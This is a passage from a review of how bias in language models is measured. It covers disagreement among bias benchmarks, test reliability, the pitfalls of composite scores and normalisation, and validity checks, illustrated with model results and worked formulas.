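The ten frontier models might have been too alike to rank. To test this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, and ran six of the eight measures on them. A wider range of models should make each measure more reliable. If the measures capture the same thing, their rankings should then start to agree.

Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA, but agreement between the measures did not rise. For the same six measures, *W* was 0.16 for the frontier models, 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the weaker six, while random rankings would average 0.17. The weaker group scored as more biased than the frontier group on only two of the six measures. Guey and colleagues conclude that the measures probably capture different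 things, but they don't call this proof.

The control supports that conclusion less than it first appears to, because only Marked Personas became reliable enough to be of much use. BiasLab and OpinionQA had reliabilities of 0.22 and 0.13, which limits their expected correlation to about 0.17, and Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had no usable reliability. Measures this noisy would show little agreement even if they captured the same thing. The control also lacked WinoBias and Hiring, the two most reliable measures, because the team never ran them on the weaker models. Running those two on all sixteen models would be the obvious next experiment.

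### Forced choices and free output

The direction of the scores gives better evidence that the measures differ. When models had to pick a candidate (Hiring) or take a position on a statement (BiasLab), they leaned towards women. When they described people freely or resolved a pronoun, they leaned towards the male stereotype. Guey and colleagues argue that random noise would not produce this split by format. The gap between +0.57 on Marked Personas and −0.37 on Hiring is too large and stable to be noise, so neither measure can replace the other.

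It is less clear whether format is the cause. OpinionQA also makes the model choose an answer, yet its score falls on the stereotyped side, and Discrim-Eval requires a yes or no but shows no direction. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* tests this more cleanly by putting the same content in two formats. One asks about a single group ("Should the school hire Mary?") and the other makes the model choose between two. Forced choices revealed stronger preferences, but not always in favour of women. Models followed stereotypes on BBQ and StereoSet, favoured women on a test that offers someone an advantage, and mostly attributed toxic remarks to men. The content of the choice seems to matter as well as the format.

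Measures that lean in opposite directions can still order the models similarly. These four models show how:

| Model | Marked Personas | WinoBias | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Mistral Large is the most biased model on WinoBias and the least biased on Hiring when bias is measured as distance from zero. Ranked this way, the nine models' published scores on the two measures have a correlation of about −0.60. Ranking the models by signed score instead gives a correlation of about 0.55, roughly as high as the measures' reliabilities allow. Models that followed stereotypes more on WinoBias tended to favour women less in hiring. Perhaps some developers have pushed their models further from male defaults than others have, shifting scores on both measures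 from different starting points.

Neither correlation is statistically significant with nine models, and the scales are not quite equivalent, since WinoBias measures stereotyping while Hiring measures a preference for one gender. But the same shift appears across all eight measures, where using signed scores raises *W* from 0.07 to 0.21 (p = 0.09). Guey and colleagues attribute this to a shared lean, which they distinguish from agreement about which model is most biased. That distinction is right for a buyer who wants the model nearest zero. Still, a shared lean would be odd if the measures captured unrelated things, so the case that they measure "different things" is weaker than the headline *W* suggests.

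### Age and social class

Guey and colleagues repeated the study on age and social class, using the eight measures that did not depend on gendered words. Social class gave much the same result as gender. The six unsaturated measures had a *W* of 0.10 (p = 0.82). On Hiring, the models picked the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions, for a score of −0.96, while the personas they wrote leaned towards the class stereotype, at +0.30. A score so close to −1 also leaves Hiring little room to separate the models, which is saturation at the biased end of the scale.

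On age, by contrast, the measures agreed more than chance would predict (*W* = 0.32, p = 0.012). Guey and colleagues do not rely on this result because it covers only seven models and loses significance when they drop either of two pairs of measures. The p-value rises to 0.054 without BBQ and BiasAsker, the pair saturated on gender, and to 0.14 without BiasAsker and OpinionQA, the pair that varied least on age.

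Caution is warranted, but these checks do not show that the agreement was an accident. BBQ was not saturated on age, so there was little reason to drop it. The other check excluded measures with a standard deviation below 0.06, but the social class analysis kept BiasAsker, whose standard deviation was 0.03. Dropping measures also makes real agreement harder to detect. The age result could be a weak but real agreement, and finding out would require testing more models.

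### Refusals as an outcome

Two of the models missing from the age ranking, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were available for testing but declined to choose between candidates by age. Claude also refused every Hiring item on gender, on the grounds that names were no basis for the decision, but it refused only 8% of the items on social class.

Refusing to make a hiring decision based on a name is arguably the right response, but there is no good way to rank it. If the tester scores a refusal as "least biased", a model can rank first by refusing everything. Scoring it as neutral would record zero bias when nothing was measured. Guey and colleagues excluded the models that refused, so a model that refused on one measure was also removed from the ranking on all the others. They recommend that future audits report refusals as a separate outcome next to the bias score.

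Cautious answers can also make measures disagree. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five models on nationality bias by BBQ accuracy, by the verdicts of a language model judge, and by differences in sentiment. All three methods covered the same nationalities. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ but second with the judge. In one BBQ item, the speaker regrets inviting a British friend along with an Iranian one, because the British friend was rude to everybody. Asked who is a rude guest, Llama replied "Not answerable", which BBQ counts as wrong. Berrayana and colleagues suggest that such caution lowered Llama's rank on BBQ and raised it with the judge.

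The rankings were compared by eye, without a reliability check or a chance baseline, and covered only five models. Still, the example shows why a tester should count non-answers separately for ambiguous and disambiguated questions.

### How many items a ranking needs

More test items make a measure more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many times longer a test has to be:

k = r*(1 − r) / [r(1 − r*)],

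where r is the current reliability and r* is the target. Marked Personas has 40 items and a reliability of 0.392. For a target of 0.8, k = (0.8 × 0.608) / (0.392 × 0.2) = 6.2, so it would need about 248 items. By the same formula, Guey and colleagues estimate about 1,000 items for BiasLab, which has 32, and about 38 for Hiring, which has 12.

These item counts are rough, partly because the 95% interval for the reliability of Marked Personas runs from −0.20 to 0.97. The measure would need 640 items if its true reliability were 0.2, but only about 69 if it were 0.7. The formula also assumes that the new items resemble the old ones and that the models continue to differ as much as they do now. A buyer comparing models that differ more could use fewer items.

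Adding items would also raise the highest correlation that two measures can reach. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.8 could correlate at up to 0.8, so a low correlation between them would be much more informative than one between today's short tests.

### Evidence from other comparisons

Testing more models increases statistical power. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, and kept 48 after removing those that were saturated or too sensitive to answer formatting. They borrowed two ideas from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that measures of the same concept correlate strongly, and discriminant validity means that they correlate less strongly with measures of other concepts.

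Bias benchmarks did poorly on the first test, with many rank correlations near or below zero. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. Bias may have several parts that do not necessarily vary together, so Desai and colleagues do not take the weak correlations as evidence that the benchmarks are badly built.

They also found that a benchmark's design often mattered more than its subject. Scores for gender and race bias within one benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias across benchmarks. In a wider analysis, a shared answer format predicted higher correlations more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Benchmarks in which a language model judges free-form answers mostly formed a group of their own.

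*Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven metrics on eight models and nine collections of text. Its Metric Agreement Score measures how far metrics agree in their bias rankings, and its Model Agreement Score does the same for models. Metrics of the same type often behaved independently. For example, HONEST was independent of toxicity metrics, although both score generated text. This is plausible because HONEST relies on a word list, unlike toxicity classifiers.

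On the other score, the bias rankings for DeepSeek models were the reverse of those for most other models. Asgari and colleagues therefore doubt that a method for reducing bias will work equally well on every model. The reversal also means that measures that agree on one model family may not agree on another. However, the sample is small, and finding no correlation among a few models is weak evidence that two metrics are independent.

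### What agreement can and cannot prove

Some measures do agree. *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models* (Hosseinpour, 2026) compared gender measures on seven models trained to detect toxic comments. One measure was how much more often a model wrongly flagged harmless comments mentioning men than ones mentioning women. Its ranking of the models closely matched the rankings from two measures of how well a model's probabilities separate toxic comments from harmless ones. A tester could probably use any of the three to rank these models on this task.

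The agreement is weaker evidence that the measures are right because all three are calculated from the same models' scores. If the human labels for "toxic" reflected prejudice, the measures would all contain the same error and still agree.

Shared scoring tools can have the same effect. In Berrayana and colleagues' study, the judge scored "They are competitive" better than a longer, more careful answer to the question of why men are obsessed with sports, possibly because the longer answer repeated the word "obsession". Two datasets scored by that judge could agree on a ranking that partly reflects writing style. Benchmarks can also agree because models with more general ability score better on them. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. A model that reasons badly can pick the stereotyped answer by mistake,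 so a model that reasons well may look fair on several question-answering tests because it makes fewer such mistakes.

Two measures can agree because they share a flaw. To check for this, a tester can compare measures that have as little in common as possible, such as a multiple-choice test and a count of real decisions. If they still agree, a shared flaw is less likely. It also helps to check that neither measure correlates just as strongly with something irrelevant, such as general knowledge.

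Low agreement needs similar care. It may come from noise, from models that are too alike to rank, or from measures that capture different things. Using more items reduces noise, and a more varied set of models is easier to rank. If two measures still disagree, the remaining question is whether they are complementary.

Desai and colleagues give an example from outside bias testing. Some benchmarks check that a model refuses harmful requests, and others check that it does not refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, so the two kinds rank models very differently. Anyone choosing a chatbot for the public would clearly want to see both results.

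## Whether scores can be combined

Combining measures can mean printing their scores side by side, dropping measures that duplicate each other, or merging several scores into one composite score. Printing the scores side by side is the simplest option and loses no information. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), for example, tests ten models on four kinds of task and reports F1 for two of those kinds and a bias score from a judge model for the other two. Averaging the four columns as they stand would be meaningless, because a high F1 is good and a high bias score is bad. Dropping and merging both discard information, so a tester needs a reason for doing either.

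### Dropping measures that duplicate each other

Reduction worked well in a study of photographs. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) applied 17 metrics to 20 collections of face photographs that developers use to train software to recognise expressions. The metrics describe the photographs, not any model's outputs. Ten measure how well a collection represents different ages, races and genders. The other seven measure whether a group appears unusually often with a particular emotion, such as when the happy faces are disproportionately female.

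To find metrics that duplicate each other, the team ranked the collections by each metric and calculated rank correlations. With two outliers excluded, most correlations among the representation metrics were above 0.71, and the average was 0.88. Two metrics of evenness formed one cluster, with a correlation of 0.96. A second cluster contained four metrics that combine evenness with the number of groups, and the Berger-Parker index, which is the largest group's share of the photographs. Among the metrics of the overall link between group and emotion, every correlation was at least 0.91. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues therefore suggest keeping one metric from each representation cluster and one for the overall link with emotion.

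Some of this agreement follows from algebra. The second cluster includes both Shannon entropy, H, and the effective number of groups, which equals e^H, so these two metrics always rank collections the same way. A collection split evenly between men and women has an entropy of 0.69 and an effective number of 2. With a 90/10 split, the figures are 0.33 and 1.38. The effective number is the better one to keep because readers can understand "equivalent to 1.4 equally large groups."

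The rest of the agreement depends on which collections are compared. The Berger-Parker index is 0.50 for both a 50/25/25 split and a 50/49/1 split, although the second nearly leaves out a group. The effective number of groups is 2.83 for the first and 2.10 for the second. If a tester's collections differ mainly in how well they represent small minorities, a correlation across these 20 collections is not a good reason to drop the effective number.

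A metric that correlates weakly with the others isn't necessarily worth keeping, either. One of the two outliers was a count of the groups present, which adds information that the evenness metrics ignore, though a single photograph can change it. The other was the imbalance ratio, which divides the size of the smallest group by that of the largest. Its low correlation comes from a defect in the metric. One collection contains only Japanese women, and it scores a perfect 1 for gender because its only gender group is both the smallest and the largest.

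Testers should remove duplicate metrics before combining scores. The four mixed metrics provide almost the same information, so averaging them with one unrelated metric would give that information four fifths of the weight.

### Two grounds for a composite score

Measurement theory offers two justifications for merging scores. The first is that the scores are noisy readings of one quantity, like several thermometers in the same room. They should then rise and fall together, and their average should be more accurate than any one of them. Theorists call this a reflective measure.

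The second is that the composite is a formative measure, meaning that its parts and their weights define it, as a basket of goods defines a cost-of-living index. The index can be useful even if rent and the price of bread don't move together, but someone has to justify which items are in the basket and how much each counts.

Low correlations undermine the first justification, once the tester has allowed for unreliability, but do not affect the second. The first is hard to claim for gender bias in general, because the tools in the ten-model comparison ranked models no more consistently than chance. Choosing prompts until the measures correlate, as CAIRO does, would not help, because the search itself produces the correlation. Most composites of bias measures therefore need the second justification.

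### Scores that cancel

Suppose a model scores +0.6 on one signed measure, favouring men, and −0.6 on another, favouring women. The average is zero, the same as for a model with no bias on either.

Real scores also cancel out when averaged. In the data from Guey and colleagues, Kimi K2 scored +0.50 when it described imaginary people and −0.66 when it chose between job candidates. Its eight signed scores average −0.01, the closest to zero of the ten models. Without the signs, its average is 0.25, and four models have lower averages. One of those four is DeepSeek V3.2, which has the highest signed average, at 0.14.

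Guey and colleagues used such signed averages to compare American and Chinese models, weighting every measure equally. The two groups averaged +0.03 and +0.02. They warn that these averages show only the net direction of bias, and that individual scores ranged from about −0.8 to +0.7. In this case the averages are still close without the signs, at 0.24 and 0.25.

Missing scores can also distort an average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the hiring items, so its signed average of +0.04 covers seven measures, while Kimi K2's average of −0.01 covers eight. Most of the models favoured women in hiring, so leaving that measure out pushes an average towards men. On the seven measures that both models completed, Kimi K2 averages +0.08, twice Claude Sonnet 4's average.

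Squaring the scores before averaging stops them from cancelling. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) describes a Bias Index, proposed in earlier research, that works this way:

Bias Index = √[average of (metric − ideal value)²].

The scores of +0.6 and −0.6 now give 0.6. But a system counts as unbiased if its index is 0.1 or less. If nine metrics score 0 and the tenth scores 0.3, the index is √(0.09/10) = 0.095, so the system passes even though the 0.3 could be a gap of 30 percentage points between groups' interview rates.

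Before combining scores, a tester also has to make sure that a higher number means better on all of them or worse on all of them. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports high disagreement among three metrics of a face recognition system. The study is weak evidence about bias, since its "groups" are based on the initials of people's names, but it shows how metrics can appear to disagree only because they run in opposite directions. In its table, accuracy falls steadily from the first group to the last while both error rates rise, so all three metrics agree about which group fares worst. The paper's disagreement index is 0.91 for that table as it stands, but 0.02 if we first turn accuracy into an error rate.

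*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each possible answer a number, with positive numbers always meaning a desirable outcome, such as high credibility or low risk. Because the direction is the same for every task, the scores can be combined into one global score. They can still cancel out if a model favours someone on one task and disfavours them on another.

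### When adding a model changes the order

Scores on different scales should be converted to a common scale before they are combined, which is called normalisation. Without it, one metric can outweigh another merely because of its scale. If an employer selects 10% of men and 5% of women, the difference in selection rates is 0.05 away from its ideal of 0, while the ratio is 0.5 away from its ideal of 1. In an index that squares these distances, the ratio counts a hundred times as much as the difference, though both describe the same two percentages.

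One simple method is to divide each score by the highest score in its column. Suppose two models have these gaps between groups, where lower is better:

| | Stereotyping | Quality of service | Stereotyping / 0.20 | Service / 0.30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Model Y | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Model Y looks less biased. Now the tester adds Model Z, which has little stereotyping but serves one group very badly:

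| | Stereotyping | Quality of service | Stereotyping / 0.20 | Service / 0.60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model Y | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Model Z | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Model X now looks less biased than Model Y, though neither has changed. Adding Model Z doubled the highest service gap, so each point of that gap now counts half as much in the combined score. A vendor could exploit this by adding a very poor model to the comparison.

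Z-scores also depend on which models are in the comparison. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) merged results from 12 datasets, covering nine uses from medicine to news summaries, into one fairness score for each of eight models. For each dataset, they subtracted the eight models' average from each model's result, divided by the standard deviation, and converted the answer to a 0-to-1 scale on which higher is fairer. An average model gets 0.5, and a score of 0.8 means only that a model did much better than the others. If all eight were badly biased, some would still score above 0.5, and adding a ninth could change every score.

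A tester can avoid this by dividing each gap by a limit fixed in advance. If the largest acceptable gap is 0.20 for both harms, X scores 1.00 and Y scores 0.80, regardless of what else is in the comparison. The limits then act as weights, so the tester has to justify them.

### Choosing the parts and the weights

Mekky and colleagues give medicine, law, recruitment and mental health a weight of 3 because bias in these uses can cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, such as a wrong diagnosis or a lost job. Education, recommendations and translation get 2, and news summaries and general chatbots get 1. They call these weights value judgments and tell users to change them to suit their own priorities. For instance, translating medical instructions would belong with the uses weighted 3.

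The number of datasets also acts as a weight. Medicine and recruitment are both in the severe tier, but medicine has two datasets and recruitment has one, so medicine accounts for 6 of the 27 weight points and recruitment for 3.

The paper reports that weighting by harm substantially changed the model ranking, but its unweighted totals don't match the scores it prints. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's twelve scores average 60.9 out of 100, but the printed total is 76.3. With the correct averages, weighting only swaps the models in second and third place and two nearly tied models at the bottom.

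One of the twelve scores, the composite for open-ended text, also has a sign error. It averages a sentiment score and a toxicity score. Positive sentiment is marked as better in the paper's results table, but the formula lowers the composite for it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the most positive text and got 0.37, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the least positive and got 0.78. Correcting the sign would give them about 0.73 and 0.45, and would move GPT-4.1-mini from third place overall to second. Nobody could find this error from the final score alone, which is a good reason to publish the component scores too.

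A composite score can also be high for a model that performs poorly. On legal judgments, the smallest Llama model got a fairness score of 0.75 and GPT-4.1 got 0.33, because the Llama model's results differed less between groups. But the Llama model was about equally bad for every group, with an F1 of only 12% to 15%, compared with 60% to 67% for GPT-4.1.

The ICAT score, which *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) uses, tries to prevent this by multiplying fairness by competence:

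ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

LMS is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, and SS is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A perfect model has an ICAT of 100, and one that always follows stereotypes has an ICAT of 0. Random guessing gives an LMS and SS of 50, and therefore an ICAT of 50. But a competent model with an LMS of 80 and an SS of 69 also has an ICAT of 50, after rounding. The two would need different fixes, so a developer still has to look at LMS and SS separately.

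Some researchers derive weights from the data instead of from a judgment about harm. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates the quality of benchmarks rather than bias, uses CRITIC, a method that gives a part more weight if its scores vary widely and overlap little with those of the other parts. The three parts received nearly equal weights of 33%, 36% and 32%. This method could work very badly for bias, because if every model served deaf users equally badly, the scores would not vary and the measure would get no weight.

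### The BabyLM composite

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) uses a composite bias score to study how models acquire bias. The composite is the average of two scores, from CrowS-Pairs and the within-sentence part of StereoSet. Three scores for language ability are averaged separately. BabyLMs are small language models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. The researchers wanted to know whether low-compute experiments on them could replace experiments on BERT, which takes more than 500 hours of processor time to train.

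The two bias scores share a scale, with 50 as the ideal, so they are easy to average, but that doesn't justify averaging them. Trhlik and colleagues report that the scores correlate positively with each other, but less strongly than bias correlates with ability. They take this as a reason to merge the scores, since each captures only part of a model's behaviour. This is a formative argument, which would need a reason for including these two tests and weighting them equally. A limited correlation is weak evidence that both tests measure the same quantity.

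Even that correlation may partly reflect ability. A model needs a good deal of language ability before it can prefer a stereotype. The composite bias score correlated with the composite ability score at 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and at 0.75 across 16 standard models. If the two bias tests each correlated with ability at 0.7 and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

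High and low scores can also cancel out in the composite, so a model that scores 60 on one test and 40 on the other averages a perfect 50. When the team tried a method for removing racial bias, the composite did not fall, which could mean that the method failed or that racial bias fell while another bias rose.

The composite would be a poor basis for choosing a model, but it is more defensible for the study's purpose. The study tested whether methods for reducing bias move small models and BERT in the same direction, and they mostly did. Trhlik and colleagues recommend the composite for overall trends and more specialised tests for particular biases.

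### What averaging does to noise

The best statistical argument for a composite is that noise averages out. If m measures capture the same quantity equally well, and ρ is the average correlation between them, then

reliability of the composite = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Combining five measures with an average correlation of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.83, much better than the 0.5 of any single measure. With an average correlation of 0.1, five measures give only 0.36, and reaching 0.8 would take 36 measures.

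Guey and colleagues suggest merging many tools as one way to get defensible rankings. The average rank correlation among their eight gender measures was highest with signed scores, at about 0.1, which implies a reliability of about 0.47 for the average of all eight. Getting defensible rankings this way would therefore require dozens of measures.

If the measures capture unrelated things, averaging them doesn't make the score more reliable. The noise shrinks, but so do the real differences between models, because a model that does well on one measure tends to score near the middle on the others. The average of eight unrelated measures, each with a reliability of 0.4, also has a reliability of 0.4.

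### A single decision

There is also a practical argument for combining scores. A buyer who can deploy only one model has to trade one harm against another even if nobody writes down the weights, and writing them down at least lets other people challenge them.

The buyer can often avoid choosing exact weights by finding the ratio of weights at which the decision would change. Model X scores 0.10 lower than Model Y on stereotyping, and Model Y scores 0.18 lower than Model X on the service gap. X is the better choice only if a point of stereotyping matters more than 0.18 / 0.10 = 1.8 times as much as a point of the service gap. People who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on whether the ratio is above or below 1.8. Model Z does not affect this calculation.

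### Thresholds and dominance

In an average, a good score on one harm can make up for a very low score on another. Setting a minimum score for each harm prevents this. With the fairness scores from *HALF*, only GPT-4.1-mini would pass a minimum of 0.30 on every dataset. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest composite score but would fail because it scored 0.28 on legal judgments. Both would pass at 0.25, and no model would pass at 0.45. These scores are relative to the eight models compared, so a threshold used in practice should apply to the original gaps between groups.

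When a model must pass a threshold on every measure, a near miss counts as a failure, and an acceptable model becomes more likely to fail as measures are added. If noise alone gives it a 5% chance of failing each of 12 independent tests, its chance of failing at least one is 46%. Using more test items per measure would reduce this problem.

Under another rule, called dominance, one model is better than another only if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights or common scale, but it often leaves two models unranked. None of the eight models in *HALF* dominates another on all 12 datasets. That isn't surprising, because if the measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two models dominates the other would be 1 in 2 with two measures but only 1 in 2,048 with 12.

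Dominance is more useful for comparing two versions of one model. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. Suppose an update cuts a gender gap from 0.30 to 0.10 but raises a religious gap from 0.10 to 0.20. A composite score that averages the two gaps would improve from 0.20 to 0.15. Under the dominance rule, the developer could not call the new version better without explaining why the larger religious gap is acceptable. But the rule needs a margin for noise, or random variation in a single measure could block almost any update.

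## Organising a comparison and making the choice

A tester can only compare the measures that someone thought to include, and there are many. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 109 fairness metrics, more than 20 of them widely used. How the tester arranges the candidates also affects which differences between them are easy to see.

### Four ways to arrange the measures

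Dev and colleagues arrange 43 measures by task, then by demographic dimension and proxy. A tester who has already fixed the group and the task can therefore find the candidates in one place. The arrangement also exposes gaps. Every measure they list for coreference resolution concerns gender, so a tester interested in age would have to build a new one. The drawback is that neighbouring measures look interchangeable. GAP and WinoBias share a task and a dimension, but GAP tests quality of service, while WinoBias tests mainly for stereotyping.

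Sorting the same list by harm shows that difference. It also shows that the question-answering measures all address stereotyping and erasure, not quality of service, so a company whose product misunderstands some groups' questions would find no suitable measure among them. But the harm labels are judgements, and two measures with the same label can work very differently. For example, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias both count as tests of stereotyping, but CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of sentences, while WinoBias checks whom a model takes a pronoun to refer to.

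Gallegos and colleagues sort metrics by what each requires from the model, which makes their scheme the quickest for ruling out metrics when a tester has limited access to the model. They also keep datasets separate from metrics and consider which metrics suit each dataset, which helps testers find combinations that the dataset's makers never tried. A metric's class reveals little about harm, however, since a toxicity score and a count of male pronouns fall in the same class.

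Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, starts from the use case, meaning a model together with the prompts it will receive. In Bouchard's experiments, GPT-3.5 produced toxic text about 73 times as often when it completed sentences labelled as challenging as when it completed mild ones, a difference that a single score for the model would hide. However, two companies that each test on their own prompts can't tell from the scores whose model is less biased. The approach also requires a known population of prompts, which rules out public chatbots, whose users can type anything.

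For a particular system, it makes sense to start with the use case, because that determines who could be harmed. The tester can then name the harms, rule out metrics that require unavailable access, and look up the remaining ones by task and dimension. A tester who starts with the list of published metrics may pick a familiar one and find a harm to fit it afterwards.

### Documenting two measures side by side

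Dev and colleagues propose questions that the makers of a bias measure should answer in writing. Some concern the measure's motivation: how it defines bias, which harm that definition relates to, and which language and culture it suits. Others concern the data, including whether the proxy could itself do harm, as when researchers guess people's gender from their names. The rest concern the metric, including what a tester should use alongside it and whether a good score could prove that a system is unbiased.

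They answered these questions for WinoBias. The table shortens their answers and adds matching ones for GAP:

| Question | WinoBias | GAP |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as bias? | Better performance when the pronoun fits the job's majority gender | Better performance for one gender |
| Which harms? | Stereotyping and erasure, mixed in one score | Quality of service |
| Which groups? | Men and women | Men and women |
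| What is the proxy? | Occupations | Names and pronouns |
| Where does the text come from? | Researchers' own sentences, with jobs from US labour statistics | Wikipedia |
| What is the metric? | Difference in F1, ideally 0 | Ratio of F1, ideally 1 |
| What can a perfect score miss? | Other jobs, other stereotypes, "they" | Stereotyped errors that cancel out, "they" |

The second row shows that the two measures are complementary, and the last row shows that a tester concerned about nonbinary people needs a third measure. Writing the answers down can also expose a weak assumption. Dev and colleagues describe the labour statistics as an objective source. The statistics do objectively measure who does a job, but they don't measure stereotypes, which are beliefs about who does it. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that people may see a job as male even if more women do it. The dataset also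 stays the same while the workforce changes.

Dev and colleagues recommend revisiting the answers periodically. They found that a 2019 measure of regard had few alternatives when it was released but several by the time they documented it. The measure's developers found that regard and sentiment scores agree closely on some kinds of prompt and differ greatly on others, which is a good reason to report both.

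Dev and colleagues warn that documenting a measure does not ensure that it is valid, and documentation may give the false impression that it is. The WinoBias column would look just as complete if every test sentence were faulty, and Blodgett and colleagues did find faults in most of the sentences they read. The answers to the questionnaire are therefore best treated as preparation for testing the measure. A long questionnaire may also put people off.

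### Checking validity

A measure can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from American healthcare, where software selected patients for extra help. It was meant to find those with the greatest need for care, but it predicted the cost of their care instead. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so less had been spent on them for the same level of need. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Checking how accurately the software predicted costs would not have exposed the problem.

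Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of validity, which translate into checks on a bias measure:

| Validity | What to check |
|---|---|
| Face | Whether the scores look plausible |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole harm and nothing else |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with sound measures of the same harm |
| Discriminant | Whether it also tracks something irrelevant, such as general ability |
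| Predictive | Whether it predicts related outcomes that did not go into the score |
| Hypothesis | Whether the scores support well-founded expectations about the harm |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores |

Van der Wal and colleagues treat validity as a matter of degree rather than something a measure passes or fails. They concentrate on content, convergent and discriminant validity (they call the last "divergent"). They leave out consequential validity because the effects of using a measure do not show whether it captures what it should. That distinction is logical, but a tester still has to consider the effects. Jacobs and Wallach report that when American school districts judged teachers by changes in pupils' test scores, some teachers began to teach to the test. Developers could similarly train a model to do well on whichever bias measure a regulator prescribes.

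Van der Wal and colleagues suggest deliberately making a model more biased and checking that the score gets worse, which requires no second measure. They also recommend comparing correlations across both harms and methods. Two measures of gender bias that use different methods should agree more closely than a measure of gender bias and an unrelated measure that share a method. If the second pair agrees more closely, the scores may mainly reflect the method. Desai and colleagues found signs of this when they compared benchmarks.

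Reliability also needs several checks, because noise has several sources. Annotators may disagree about the test items, different items may give inconsistent results, or rewording a prompt may change the score. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. The measure is far more likely than the teacher to have caused that jump. The cause can be harder to find with language models. Earlier researchers retrained BERT with different random seeds and got inconsistent gender-bias scores. According to van der Wal and colleagues, either the measure was unreliable or each training run had produced a differently biased model.

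A sound measure is of little use if nobody knows what to do with the result. Bouchard calls a set of metrics actionable partly because a tester can calculate them from a system's outputs alone, but acting on a score takes more than calculating it. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest settling in advance what an ideal score would be, what counts as low and who decides. They also warn that a score twice as high does not necessarily mean twice as much bias, so a developer who cuts a score from 0.2 to 0.1 can't assume that the harm has halved. They add that a measure may separate extreme bias from high bias but not high from moderate.

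### A decision framework, step by step

Bouchard's framework leads from a description of a system to a list of metrics, which an accompanying software toolkit, LangFair, can calculate. The tester first identifies the task: generating text, classifying, or recommending. The next step is to check whether the prompts mention a protected attribute, such as sex or race, or whether each input belongs to a person in a known group. Then the tester finds out what the people with a stake in the system think fairness requires. The answers determine the metrics:

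| Task | Circumstances | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | Always | Toxicity |
| Generating text | Prompts mention a group | Also stereotyping, and changes when the group changes |
| Classifying people | Groups should get positive predictions equally often | Demographic parity |
| Classifying people | Equal rates not required; a positive prediction brings help | Gaps in false negatives |
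| Classifying people | Equal rates not required; a positive prediction brings punishment | Gaps in false positives |
| Recommending | Prompts mention a group that should make no difference | Overlap and order of the recommendations |

The third step can remove metrics as well as add them. If a shop wants to recommend different products to men and women, Bouchard sees no need for a fairness test. Summaries of medical notes should sometimes differ between the sexes, so a tester might compare their sentiment but not their wording.

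The framework still leaves choices within each row. For toxicity, Bouchard recommends generating 25 responses to each of 1,000 prompts if possible. One metric, the toxic fraction, is the share of all responses that are toxic. Another, the toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 responses is toxic. If every response independently has a 1% chance of being toxic, the first metric gives 1% and the second gives

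1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%.

The first figure better estimates what a user will see in a single response, while the second is more useful for finding prompts that can go wrong.

To measure how a model's responses change with the group, the tester swaps the gendered words in a prompt, generates a response to each version and compares the two. LangFair's similarity metrics need a baseline, which is the average similarity between pairs of responses to an identical prompt. If that baseline is 0.80 and responses about men and women also average 0.80, the differences come from the model's ordinary randomness and not from gender.

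The check for protected attributes also depends on the word list. Bouchard's examples of gender words include pronouns and family terms but no names, so "Summarise Emily's complaint" would pass as a prompt that doesn't mention gender. Bouchard accepts that some risk of stereotyping remains even when prompts pass this check. The risk from names is obvious enough that a tester should add them to the list.

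### A few measures or many

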